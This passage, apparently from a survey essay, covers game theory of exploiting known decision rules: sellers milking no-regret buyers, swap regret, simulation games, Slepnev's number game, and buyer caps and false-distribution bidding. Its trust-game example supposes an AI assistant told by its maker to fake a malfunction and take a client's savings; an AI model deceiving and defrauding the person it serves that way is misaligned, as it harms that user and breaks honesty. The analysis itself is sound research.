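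The two camps are fairly close on which policy to write. The review concedes that agents known to refuse face less blackmail, and that an engineer should take this into account. It adds that the engineer could get the same protection from a vengeful causal agent, which refuses because it would rather bring the blackmailer down too. It also warns that somebody might punish agents *because* they follow a refusing theory. Against causal decision theory, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a scenario in which an agent following the theory makes a single voluntary choice that loses money on average, so such agents can be exploited even without threats.

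### Selling to a buyer that learns

A rule for learning from experience is also a policy, and a seller who knows a buyer's rule can exploit it without learning any of the buyer's valuations. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item to the same buyer in each of *T* rounds. The buyer's value for the item changes at random each round, and only the buyer sees it. An algorithm chooses the buyer's bids.

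Designers usually judge such algorithms by their regret, which is how much more the best fixed bid for each value would have earned over all the rounds than the algorithm did. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. Braverman and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most bidding for advertisements on Bing was consistent with no-regret learning.

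Many standard algorithms with this guarantee, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3, are also mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an option that has clearly earned less than another so far. Formally, if option *i*'s total earnings are more than *γT* below option *j*'s, the algorithm picks *i* with probability at most *γ*, where *γ* shrinks to zero as *T* grows.

In the paper's main example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer half of the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time, and $1 the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth $600 to the buyer in total, and a seller who posts the best fixed price every round makes $300. A seller who knows that the buyer is mean-based can give the item away for the first 600 rounds and charge $1 for the last 600. For each possible value, the buyer's algorithm keeps a running total of what the buyer would have gained so far by buying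 at that value, and it buys as long as that total is positive.

1. At a value of $1, buying never loses money, so the buyer buys throughout.
2. At 50 cents, the total climbs by 50 cents a round and reaches $300 after the free rounds. It then falls by 50 cents a round and hits zero only at the end. The buyer keeps paying $1 for something worth 50 cents to it.
3. At 25 cents, the total reaches $150 and then falls by 75 cents a round. It lasts for 200 more rounds, and the buyer stops at round 800.

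From round 601 to round 800, the buyer buys every time, which earns the seller $200. After that, it buys half the time, which earns the seller another $200. The total of $400 is a third more than the seller would make with the best fixed price.

Of the remaining $200 of value, the buyer keeps $150 from the rounds in which the item was worth $1 to it, and $50 is lost because the buyer stopped buying at 25 cents. The seller can capture nearly all of this too by offering more bids to choose from. Each bid starts out as a bargain and later becomes overpriced. The seller times the switches so that the buyer always has some bid with a good record, buys in every round and has almost nothing left at the end. Braverman and colleagues proved that, for any small share *ε*, some schedule earns the seller at least 1 − *ε* of the buyer's total value, apart from a loss per round that vanishes as *T* grows.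 The seller can fix this schedule before the first round, and it works for every distribution of values.

The buyer's algorithm goes on paying double what the item is worth because it cannot distinguish permanently high prices from a brief interruption in a long run of free items. It also has no regret, since no fixed bid would have done better for a buyer who values the item at 50 cents.

Forbidding bids above the current value helps, but the seller can still earn more than it would by charging the fixed price. The seller lets the buyer bid either 50 cents, which always wins, or 25 cents, which wins only after round 400, and the buyer pays its bid when it wins.

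- **At 25 cents**, the buyer can only buy after round 400, and pays $100 in total.
- **At 50 cents**, it bids 50 cents until the lower bid starts winning, switches at once, and also pays $100.
- **At $1**, it sticks with 50 cents to the end and pays $150. The higher bid has been earning 50 cents a round since the start. The lower one earns 75 cents a round from round 401, and catches up only at round 1,200.

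That makes $350. For some other distributions of values, this kind of declining minimum price beats the best fixed price by an arbitrarily large factor, but still captures only a tiny share of the buyer's value.

Competition between buyers doesn't remove the danger. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full extraction result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller's task is harder with several buyers, because each round's item has to go to whoever values it most, and the seller can only judge that from bids. So the seller divides the rounds into phases. In the first half of each phase, it runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's value is the best policy in such an auction, so each buyer builds up a good record for the bid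 meant for its value. In the second half, the seller adds heavy surcharges to the same auction until the buyers have paid back what they gained. Cai and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical, and it is unlikely to be used on a real advertising exchange.

Sellers that learn have a similar weakness. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) is about a seller who announces its pricing algorithm and then meets the same buyer repeatedly. Suppose each item is worth $1 to the buyer, who refuses every price above 10 cents. A standard no-regret algorithm learns to charge less than 10 cents, yet its regret is still low, because no fixed price would have earned much more from a buyer who behaves that way. One remedy is to start at the maximum price and cut it by a small percentage after each refusal, since an impatient buyer will soon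 accept. But Amin and colleagues proved that if the buyer cares about later rounds as much as early ones, every pricing algorithm loses a fixed share of the revenue it would have earned from a truthful buyer.

### Learning rules that limit the damage

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked the same question about two-player games in general. Under mild assumptions, an opponent who knows only that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm can secure almost the Stackelberg value per round. The opponent repeatedly plays the leader's best mixed strategy, and the learner gradually moves towards the follower's best reply. The learner therefore adapts to its opponent, who becomes the leader, whereas a buyer with a fixed cap makes the seller adapt.

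The opponent can do even better against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the opponent's payoff is listed first. The 0.01 stands for a small bonus that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Opponent plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

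The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

Over 1,000 rounds, the opponent can choose Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. In the first half, Left builds up a small positive record, Right stays at 0, and Middle falls to −500. After the switch, Left's record soon turns negative, which leaves Right with the best record. Middle is now the best reply, but its record takes the whole second half to return to 0. The opponent therefore earns almost 2 a round for the last 500 rounds, an average of nearly 1 over all 1,000.

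Ordinary regret doesn't reveal the problem, because no single action would have earned noticeably more than the learner did over all 1,000 rounds. Swap regret does, because it considers the rounds in which the learner played each action separately. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by playing some other action in just those rounds, then adds up the results. In the roughly 500 rounds when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 1 more each time, so the learner's swap regret is about 500.

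If a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the opponent can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove it by sorting the rounds according to what the learner played:

1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played Right. The opponent's actions in those rounds amount to some mixed strategy.
2. Right must be a best reply to that mixed strategy, except in a vanishing share of rounds. Otherwise the learner would have swap regret.
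3. So the opponent's average in those rounds is what it would get by committing to the mixed strategy and having the follower reply Right. By definition, that is no more than the Stackelberg value.
4. The same goes for Left and Middle, and therefore for the game as a whole.

Ordinary no-regret is enough for the same limit if the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum, but not in other games. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent beats the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This protection doesn't seem to sacrifice much elsewhere. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), no algorithm does better in the long run than a no-swap-regret one against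 every possible opponent.

In the selling problem, the Stackelberg value is the revenue from the best fixed price, $300 in the example. A buyer with a suitable algorithm therefore pays no more when the seller knows the algorithm than when the seller doesn't. But when the buyer's value keeps changing, it isn't enough to check whether swapping one bid for another would have done better, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that such games need a more sophisticated kind of swap regret. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that also compares its results with how it would have played if its value were lower. When its value was 50 cents, the mean-based buyer ended with a total of zero. If it had copied its own behaviour at 25 cents and stopped at round 800, it would have ended with $200. An algorithm that makes this comparison stops overpaying, and the seller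 can then earn no more than the best fixed price would bring in.

The protection can fail when several learners face one opponent. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner wants to take as much of their profit as possible. Even if each seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. They construct algorithms that prevent this without any shared source of randomness, but every seller has to use the prescribed one, and the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast method exists for general games.

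### How hard it is to find the best exploitation

An opponent may still be able to work out the best plan against a learner in some games, because Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved only that the planning problem is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a sequence of actions whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. This holds for a broad class of mean-based rules, even if the planner knows the learner's rule exactly and may randomise. The proof turns a known hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them, into a game. The opponent must spend rounds "activating" a point before earning anything from it, and activating two linked points sets off an alarm that cuts its earnings.

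In zero-sum games, the opponent can plan easily by playing its best reply to whatever the learner is about to do. Its total will fall short of the optimum by no more than the learner's regret. It also has much less to win than in other games, because its gain per round over the value of the game shrinks to zero. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same two researchers, considers a goalkeeper who learns from a penalty taker's record. It finds that even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy, a kicker who knows the goalkeeper's updating rule can, under certain conditions, still gain an amount that grows with the square root of the number of kicks. After 10,000 kicks, that is on the order of 100 goals.

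The hardness result should give a bargainer little reassurance, because it covers only worst cases, in games built to prove it that get larger as the number of rounds increases. An exploiter also needs only a plan that does better than honest dealing, even if it isn't the best one. In the example with 1,200 rounds, the seller needed just two prices and a date to switch between them.

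## When one party can simulate the other

An opponent who wants to know an agent's policy has to read its code or run a copy of it. This takes time and money, and the policy's owner often can't tell whether the opponent has done it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player, the simulator, can choose to learn what the other player is going to do, at a cost *c*, and play a best reply. The simulated player either doesn't find out that this has happened or can't react to it.

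### Simulation in a trust game

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. To win her trust, Bobble shows Alice part of the assistant's code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run it in a sandbox and see what it will do. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

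| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing.

With the last row, they can cooperate, but not reliably. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting $7,000 each time. If she stopped simulating for that reason, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both therefore randomise, and each one's probabilities leave the other indifferent:

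1. Suppose Bobble defects with probability *d*. Trusting blindly earns Alice 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* on average, and simulating earns her 25(1 − *d*) − 7. These are equal when *d* = 7/100.
2. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether Alice trusts it blindly or simulates. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. These are equal when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and simulates with probability 5/6.

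Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

The value of information of simulation is how much more the simulator would earn, before paying for the simulation, by knowing the other player's action than by making the best choice without knowing it. When Bobble defects 7% of the time, Alice would earn 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 if she knew Bobble's action, and she earns 16.25 by trusting blindly. The difference is 7, which is also the cost of simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of information must equal the cost whenever the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't. The 2.5 units that a proposer would pay to read a silent responder's threshold were also a value of information, but those thresholds were fixed, whereas Bobble chooses how often to defect.

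The bad outcome remains possible. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, the information is worth at most 0.28 × 25 = 7, so Alice has no reason to buy it and walks out. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change either.

### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more simulation

In the equilibrium with simulation, lowering the programmer's fee doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She simulates with probability 5/6, which depends only on Bobble's payoffs, and the fee doesn't affect those.

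| Cost of simulation | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | never | at least 20% | 0 | 0 |

If the cost of simulation fell, a real Alice would probably simulate more at first. Bobble would then find that defecting no longer benefited it and would defect less, which would give Alice less reason to check. Kovařík and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every game of this kind. There are finitely many critical costs, and between any two neighbouring ones there is an equilibrium in which the simulator's probabilities stay constant while the simulated player's change in proportion to the cost. Bobble therefore gains nothing when the cost falls from 15 to 1, but it gains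 a great deal when the cost falls from 25 to 15, because cooperation becomes possible.

### Who gains

If the simulation cost *c* is negative, meaning the simulator is rewarded for simulating, it always simulates. The simulated player then knows that the simulator will see its action and play a best reply, which makes the simulated player the leader. Because the simulation reveals the exact action, the leader can't profit from randomising and earns the best payoff available from a pure commitment. If *c* is too high, the simulator never simulates and the game is unchanged. For values in between, the effect depends on the game.

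**Both players can gain** from simulation when a lack of trust is the only obstacle. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which any optimal pure commitment by the simulated player would leave both better off than any Nash equilibrium. They prove that in such games, apart from some with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

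**The simulated player alone can gain**, as in what they call the Commitment Game. The simulator's payoff comes first.

| | Simulated player plays Left | Simulated player plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Simulator plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulator simulates** | 2 − *c*, 1 | 1 − *c*, 2 |

Without simulation, the simulated player gets 1 more from Left than from Right, whatever the simulator does. The simulated player therefore plays Left, the simulator replies Down, and the simulator gets 2. If the simulator always simulates, the simulated player gets 1 from Left and 2 from Right, so it switches to Right. The simulator then gets only 1, plus any subsidy. The simulator would be better off if everyone knew that it couldn't simulate. But it can't credibly promise to refuse a subsidised simulation, because accepting gives it a higher payoff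 than refusing, whatever the other player has chosen.

When simulating slightly reduces the simulator's payoff, the old equilibrium remains and a new one appears. If the reduction is 0.2, for example, the simulated player in the new equilibrium chooses Right 90% of the time, while the simulator chooses Up half the time and simulates the other half. The simulator's average payoff is then 0.9, and the simulated player's is 2.

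**Only the simulator can gain** in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, a player who can learn which side the opponent will show wins every round. If simulating reduces the payoff by *c*, that player earns 1 − *c* instead of 0, as long as *c* is below 1. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, the option to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off.

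**Simulation can leave both players worse off** if the deal depends on a secret. Suppose a founder invites a partner into a startup that will earn each of them 100, and the partner then protects the profits with a four-letter password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends the founder to jail with a payoff of −999. The founder therefore leaves the account alone, and the partner can safely accept. If the founder can simulate the partner's choice of password at a cost of *c*, stealing the money brings 200 − *c*, which is more than 100 if *c* is below 100. The theft would leave the partner with −10, so the partner turns down the invitation and neither of them earns the 100.

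In the ultimatum game, the effect of simulation depends on whether the proposer has to pay for it. Suppose the players divide 10 in whole units, and the proposer can simulate the responder to learn its threshold, the lowest offer it will accept. If the proposer is paid to simulate, a responder can set a threshold of 9 and get 9. If simulating costs anything, the equilibrium with an offer of 1 survives. A proposer who expects a threshold of 1 offers 1 without simulating, and a responder who expects that offer gains nothing by setting a higher threshold. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game survives when simulation has a cost. A responder with a tough policy should therefore make that policy as easy as possible to simulate.

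Some games work best when simulation has an intermediate cost. Kovařík and colleagues construct one in which a joint venture is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates, and unfair to the simulated player if it always does. Either player can stay out, so the venture only happens at an intermediate cost. They also prove that deciding whether simulation helps both players is co-NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always worked would imply P = NP. But for games with randomly drawn payoffs and a low simulation cost, finding all the equilibria takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

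### Small costs and small errors

A leader's advantage can depend on the follower seeing the leader's choice at no cost. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, including models of firms that compete on quantity or price, a small cost of observing the leader's choice makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe it.

The Commitment Game shows how this can happen. If the simulator is certain that the other player will choose Right, simulating would lower its payoff without telling it anything new, so it plays Up without simulating. But then the other player does better by choosing Left, which earns it 3. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore Left and Down, the same as in the game without simulation.

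Simulation errors have a similar effect. *Commitment and Observability in Games* finds that the first mover loses its advantage if its choice is observed with even slight noise. Suppose the simulator is certain that the other player will choose Right, but a simulation with a 1% error rate shows Left. The simulator should conclude that the simulation is wrong and still play Up, so the simulated player can choose Left without being punished.

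The reasoning in Morgan and Vardy and in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) is weaker when the leader's behaviour is uncertain. If the simulated player sometimes chooses Left, as in the equilibrium at a cost of 0.2, the simulator can learn something from simulating and may do so despite the cost. Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. People and software both make mistakes, so checking a policy is probably worth something in most real bargains.

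### When a simulation can't predict the random draw

An agent may randomise using a source that nobody else can predict, such as a physical random number generator. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, in which simulating the agent reveals its policy's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Such a simulation is useless against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, whereas a player whose simulation predicted the draw would win every game.

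It is also useless in a simple trust game. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will use it to make a profit of $40,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob get $20,000 each, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000 and tells Alice the probability *q* that the robot will cooperate. In thousands of dollars, trusting the robot earns her on average

20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100,

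which is positive if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83.3%. Cooperation then falls apart in four steps:

1. Bob considers a robot that always cooperates. One that cooperates 99% of the time would earn him slightly more, and Alice would still trust it after a simulation.
2. The same argument applies all the way down to 5/6, where Alice expects to gain nothing from trusting the robot.
3. Alice can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate.
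4. Without the risk of a simulation, Bob sends a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

If Alice could predict the draw, Bob would gain nothing by adding a small chance of defection, because she would walk out in exactly those cases where the robot was about to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, and never picks a response that is worse for both players than another one, simulating only that player's policy can't create an equilibrium that is better for both. The second condition rules out a responder who refuses a positive offer, so the theorem doesn't cover the ultimatum game. But a responder with a threshold of 9.99 creates much the same problem, because the proposer is left with only 0.01, less than the 0.05 a simulation costs.

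Alice does better if she can partially trust the robot. In the 2024 paper's example, she can register her business in places with higher taxes but safer banks, without the robot knowing whether she has done so. This reduces both the profits and the amount the robot can steal.

| Alice's choice | If the robot cooperates | If the robot defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Full trust** | each gains 20 | Alice loses 100, Bob gains 100 |
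| **Partial trust** | each gains 10 | Alice loses 25, Bob gains 25 |
| **Walk out** | neither gains anything | neither gains anything |

Bob can no longer push the robot's cooperation rate down to 5/6. Full trust is Alice's best reply only if the rate is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average earnings drop from about 29.4 to 11.8. So he lowers the rate only to 88.2%, which leaves Alice with about 5.9, more than enough to cover a simulation.

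In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. On average she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200, compared with nothing if she walks out. Alice's ability to give partial rather than full trust limits how much Bob can take, much as a good outside option would.

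Unpredictable randomness also solves the startup's problem. If the partner generates the password at random, the founder can learn from a simulation only that every password is equally likely, so the partner can safely agree to the deal. A bargainer may therefore want others to be able to read its policy but not its random draws, or the reverse, depending on whether the other side's worry about defection or the bargainer's worry about theft is greater.

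### Slepnev's number game

Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 in which the ability to simulate the other player seems to be a handicap. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a human and a software agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and write 1. So the human writes 9 and the agent writes 1, which leaves the agent with $1 even though it is the better predictor.

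Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can hurt an agent. In the simulation game, though, this result is expected, because the agent's number depends on the human's. That makes the human the leader, like a responder with a threshold of 9 whose policy the proposer can read. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post about the game, points out that the result would be the same if one player showed its number and left the room before the other had written anything. Another commenter objects that the human has made no binding commitment and has simply made a move. That is true, but the agent still has to choose its number with the human's already settled.

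The human's plan can work even if the agent sometimes predicts wrongly. The post also includes a smaller version of the game, in which the total must not exceed 3 and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. Suppose the agent predicts the human's number correctly with probability *p* and plays a best reply to its prediction. Writing 1 always earns the human $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the agent predicts it and nothing otherwise, for an average of $2*p*. Writing 2 therefore earns the human more on average as long as the agent is right more than half the time.

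### Whether the simulator should ignore what it learns

In Slepnev's game, the agent could have written 5 whatever the simulation showed. A human who knew the agent would do this would write 5 too, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1. Kovařík and colleagues exclude such behaviour by assuming that a simulator always plays a best reply to what it learns. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

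An updateless agent, which is supposed to choose its policy before taking any account of its input, may still fail to refuse, because that idea is hard to turn into an algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that looks for mathematical proofs of what would follow from each policy it could adopt, starting with the best outcomes. Because the agent can simulate the human, it can prove that the human writes 9. It then treats the 9 as a fact about the world, so its best reply is 1. The agent has no way to represent that the human wrote 9 *because* of what they expected the agent to do.

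*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows the same failure in a formal model of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other. The agent and the predictor both reason by searching for proofs. One has more computing power, and the other has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the first one's reasoning is sound.

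- **If the agent has the stronger axioms**, it can prove that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes only that box. It takes the one box and gets $1 million.
- **If the agent has more computing power**, it can work out what the predictor does by brute force. It treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

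To ignore a simulation successfully, the agent would therefore need, at a minimum, to settle its policy before the simulation could influence it and to recognise that the other player's choice may depend on that policy. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory general account of how to represent this dependence.

The human would also have to know, or at least suspect, that the agent will refuse. Suppose a share *r* of the people the agent meets would learn its policy and adapt to it, while the rest write 9 regardless. An agent that always gives way gets $1 from everyone. An agent that always writes 5 gets $5 from those who adapt and nothing from the others, for an average of 5*r* dollars. Refusing is the better policy if *r* is above 20%. The human in Slepnev's game knew only that the agent was good at predicting people, and writing 5 against that human would have cost the agent the $1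 it could get by giving way.

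## Revealing a rule and revealing a valuation

A seller who runs a copy of a buyer's agent can learn both which prices the agent will accept and how much the good is worth to the buyer. These differ unless the buyer accepts every deal that is better than no deal. When they differ, it can be safe or even profitable for the buyer to publish one and keep the other secret.

### One buyer and three rules

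Suppose a seller posts a price for a good that costs it nothing, and the buyer's valuation *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a buyer accepts any price up to its valuation *v*, and the seller knows this rule but knows only that *v* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts a price *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The seller does best by charging 1/2, which earns it 1/4 on average. At that price the buyer buys half the time and gains 1/4 on average when it does, so its average gain is 1/8. If the seller also learns *v*, it charges *v* and earns 1/2 on average, while the buyer gains nothing.

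Now suppose the buyer binds itself to a public rule: never pay more than 0.1, or more than *v* if *v* is lower. A seller who doesn't know *v* charges 0.1, because a higher price would never sell and a lower one would earn less. The buyer buys 90% of the time and gains 0.45 on average when it does, so its overall average gain is 0.405. That average stays the same if the seller learns *v*. The seller still can't charge more than 0.1 when *v* is above 0.1. When *v* is below 0.1, it charges *v*, which adds 0.005 to its average earnings and leaves the buyer as well off as with no deal.

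| The buyer's public rule | Valuation hidden: buyer, seller | Valuation known: buyer, seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay up to *v* | 0.125, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| Pay up to 80% of *v* | 0.175, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Pay up to 0.1 or *v*, whichever is lower | 0.405, 0.09 | 0.405, 0.095 |

Xie's software buyers follow the kind of rule in the middle row. It helps the buyer in both columns, but the cap rises with the valuation, so a seller who learns the valuation also learns the cap. The fixed cap of 0.1 gives the seller almost no reason to snoop, because learning *v* is worth 0.25 to the seller against the first buyer but only 0.005 against the third. A fixed cap is therefore a good defence for buyers who can't keep their valuations secret, such as the shoppers in Alavi and Nozari's tests whose agents revealed them in conversation.

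The figure of 0.405 depends on strong assumptions. The rule has to bind, or a seller who knows *v* will charge *v*. The seller must have no other buyer, since an offer of 0.2 from somebody else would leave this buyer with nothing. And the seller must have no rule of its own, such as a public refusal to sell below 0.5. If all of this holds, the buyer would do even better with a cap of 0.01, taking nearly the whole gain.

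Public rules can also be incompatible when the two sides disagree about the value of the good. Xie considers a seller that promises to leave the buyer a share of the value and a buyer's agent that demands a share. Suppose both shares are 20%. If the seller's agent estimates the value at $110, it will charge $88, but a buyer's agent that estimates $100 will pay at most $80. The buyer's agent would refuse even if the seller proved that it had followed its rule. When the two shares are equal, trade requires the seller's estimate to be no higher than the buyer's.

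### The best rule when the seller's cost is uncertain

A cap of 0.1 rules out a deal with a seller whose cost is 0.15, so a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost has to weigh a lower price against the risk of losing the deal. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023) studies an algorithm that recommends purchases based on the good's price and its value to the buyer. The algorithm that is best for the buyer recommends fewer purchases at high prices and more at low prices than a rule that recommends buying whenever the value exceeds the price.

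The uniform example shows why. Let the seller's cost *c* also be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let only the seller know it. If the buyer accepts every profitable deal, the seller charges 1/2 + *c*/2 and the buyer averages 1/24, or about 0.042. The buyer's best public rule is to buy at a price *p* whenever

*v* ≥ 4*p* − 1.

At a price of 0.45, the buyer buys only if its valuation is at least 0.8, so it turns down some profitable deals. At 0.25, it buys even if the good is worthless to it. A seller who raises its price now loses sales much faster than before, so its best reply is to charge 1/4 + *c*/2. That is 0.25 less than before at every cost at which it still sells. The buyer's average gain doubles to 1/12, while the seller's falls from 1/12 to 1/24.

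*Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that revealing the buyer's valuation to the seller leaves both sides' overall payoffs unchanged. Prices vary more, and buyers with different valuations share the gains more equally. In the example, though, the payoffs stay the same only if the buyer changes its rule. If the valuation leaks and the buyer keeps the old rule, the seller charges (1 + *v*)/4 whenever that covers its cost, and the buyer's average payoff drops to about 0.063. The best rule for a buyer with a known valuation is to pay up to half of it, which brings the average back to 0.083. A buyer that discovers a leak should therefore change its rule.

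### Bidding as if from a false distribution

Few sellers can observe a buyer's rule directly. Advertising platforms, for instance, use past bids to estimate what bidders would pay, and a bidder who knows this can choose its bids with the estimate in mind.

The standard benchmark is an auction that the economist Roger Myerson designed in 1981. It earns the seller more than any other auction if the seller knows the distribution of each bidder's valuation. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a bidder's valuation is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) the density at *v*. The bidder's virtual value is

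*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*).

The subtracted term reflects that a seller willing to sell to a bidder at *v* has to charge that bidder less than it otherwise could when the bidder's valuation is higher. For a valuation spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2*v* − 1. The good goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that is positive, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With two such bidders, this is a second-price auction in which the winner must pay at least 1/2, the reserve price.

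In *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016), each bidder can commit to bidding as if its valuation came from a different distribution. The seller observes the bids over a long period, takes them for valuations, and runs Myerson's auction based on them. A bidder who always bids a tiny amount convinces the seller that its valuation, and hence its virtual value, is about 0. An honest rival's virtual value is below 0 half the time, and in those cases the low bidder wins for almost nothing.

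| How the two bidders behave | Bidder 1 earns | Bidder 2 earns | Seller earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both bid honestly | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Only bidder 2 pretends to have a valuation near 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both pretend, in equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In the equilibrium, a bidder with valuation *v* bids (1 + *v*)/4, so its bids look like honest bids from a bidder whose valuation is spread evenly between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller calculates a virtual value of *v*/2, which is never negative, so the seller always sells.

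Tang and Zeng's main theorem is that this contest between false distributions is strategically equivalent to a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They are equivalent because a bidder who chooses a distribution to imitate in effect chooses a virtual value to show at each valuation. The bidder wins if that virtual value is the highest, and its average payment in Myerson's auction equals the average virtual value it shows when it wins. Showing *v*/2 corresponds to bidding half one's valuation, the usual equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with two such bidders.

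The seller's 1/3 is exactly what it would earn from a second-price auction with no reserve price, which requires no knowledge of the bidders, so the seller has lost everything it gained from estimating valuations. But the bidders need a good deal of discipline. One with a valuation of 0.9 has to bid 0.475, and will sometimes lose to a bid of 0.48 that it could have beaten at a profit. If it raises its bid then, the seller will eventually notice and raise its price.

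### Thresholding the virtual value

Tang and Zeng's bidders need to know about their competition, but *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) presents a simpler method that doesn't require this knowledge. It considers a second-price auction in which the seller sets a personal reserve price for each bidder, based on that bidder's past bids. The seller picks the reserve *r* that maximises *r* times the share of bids that are at least *r*. For an honest bidder whose valuation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2.

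The seller excludes valuations below 1/2 because the bidder's virtual value is negative there. Thresholding means bidding so that the virtual value the seller calculates is zero in this range, or very slightly positive. Above 1/2 the bidder stays honest. Below 1/2 it bids

0.25/(1 − *v*),

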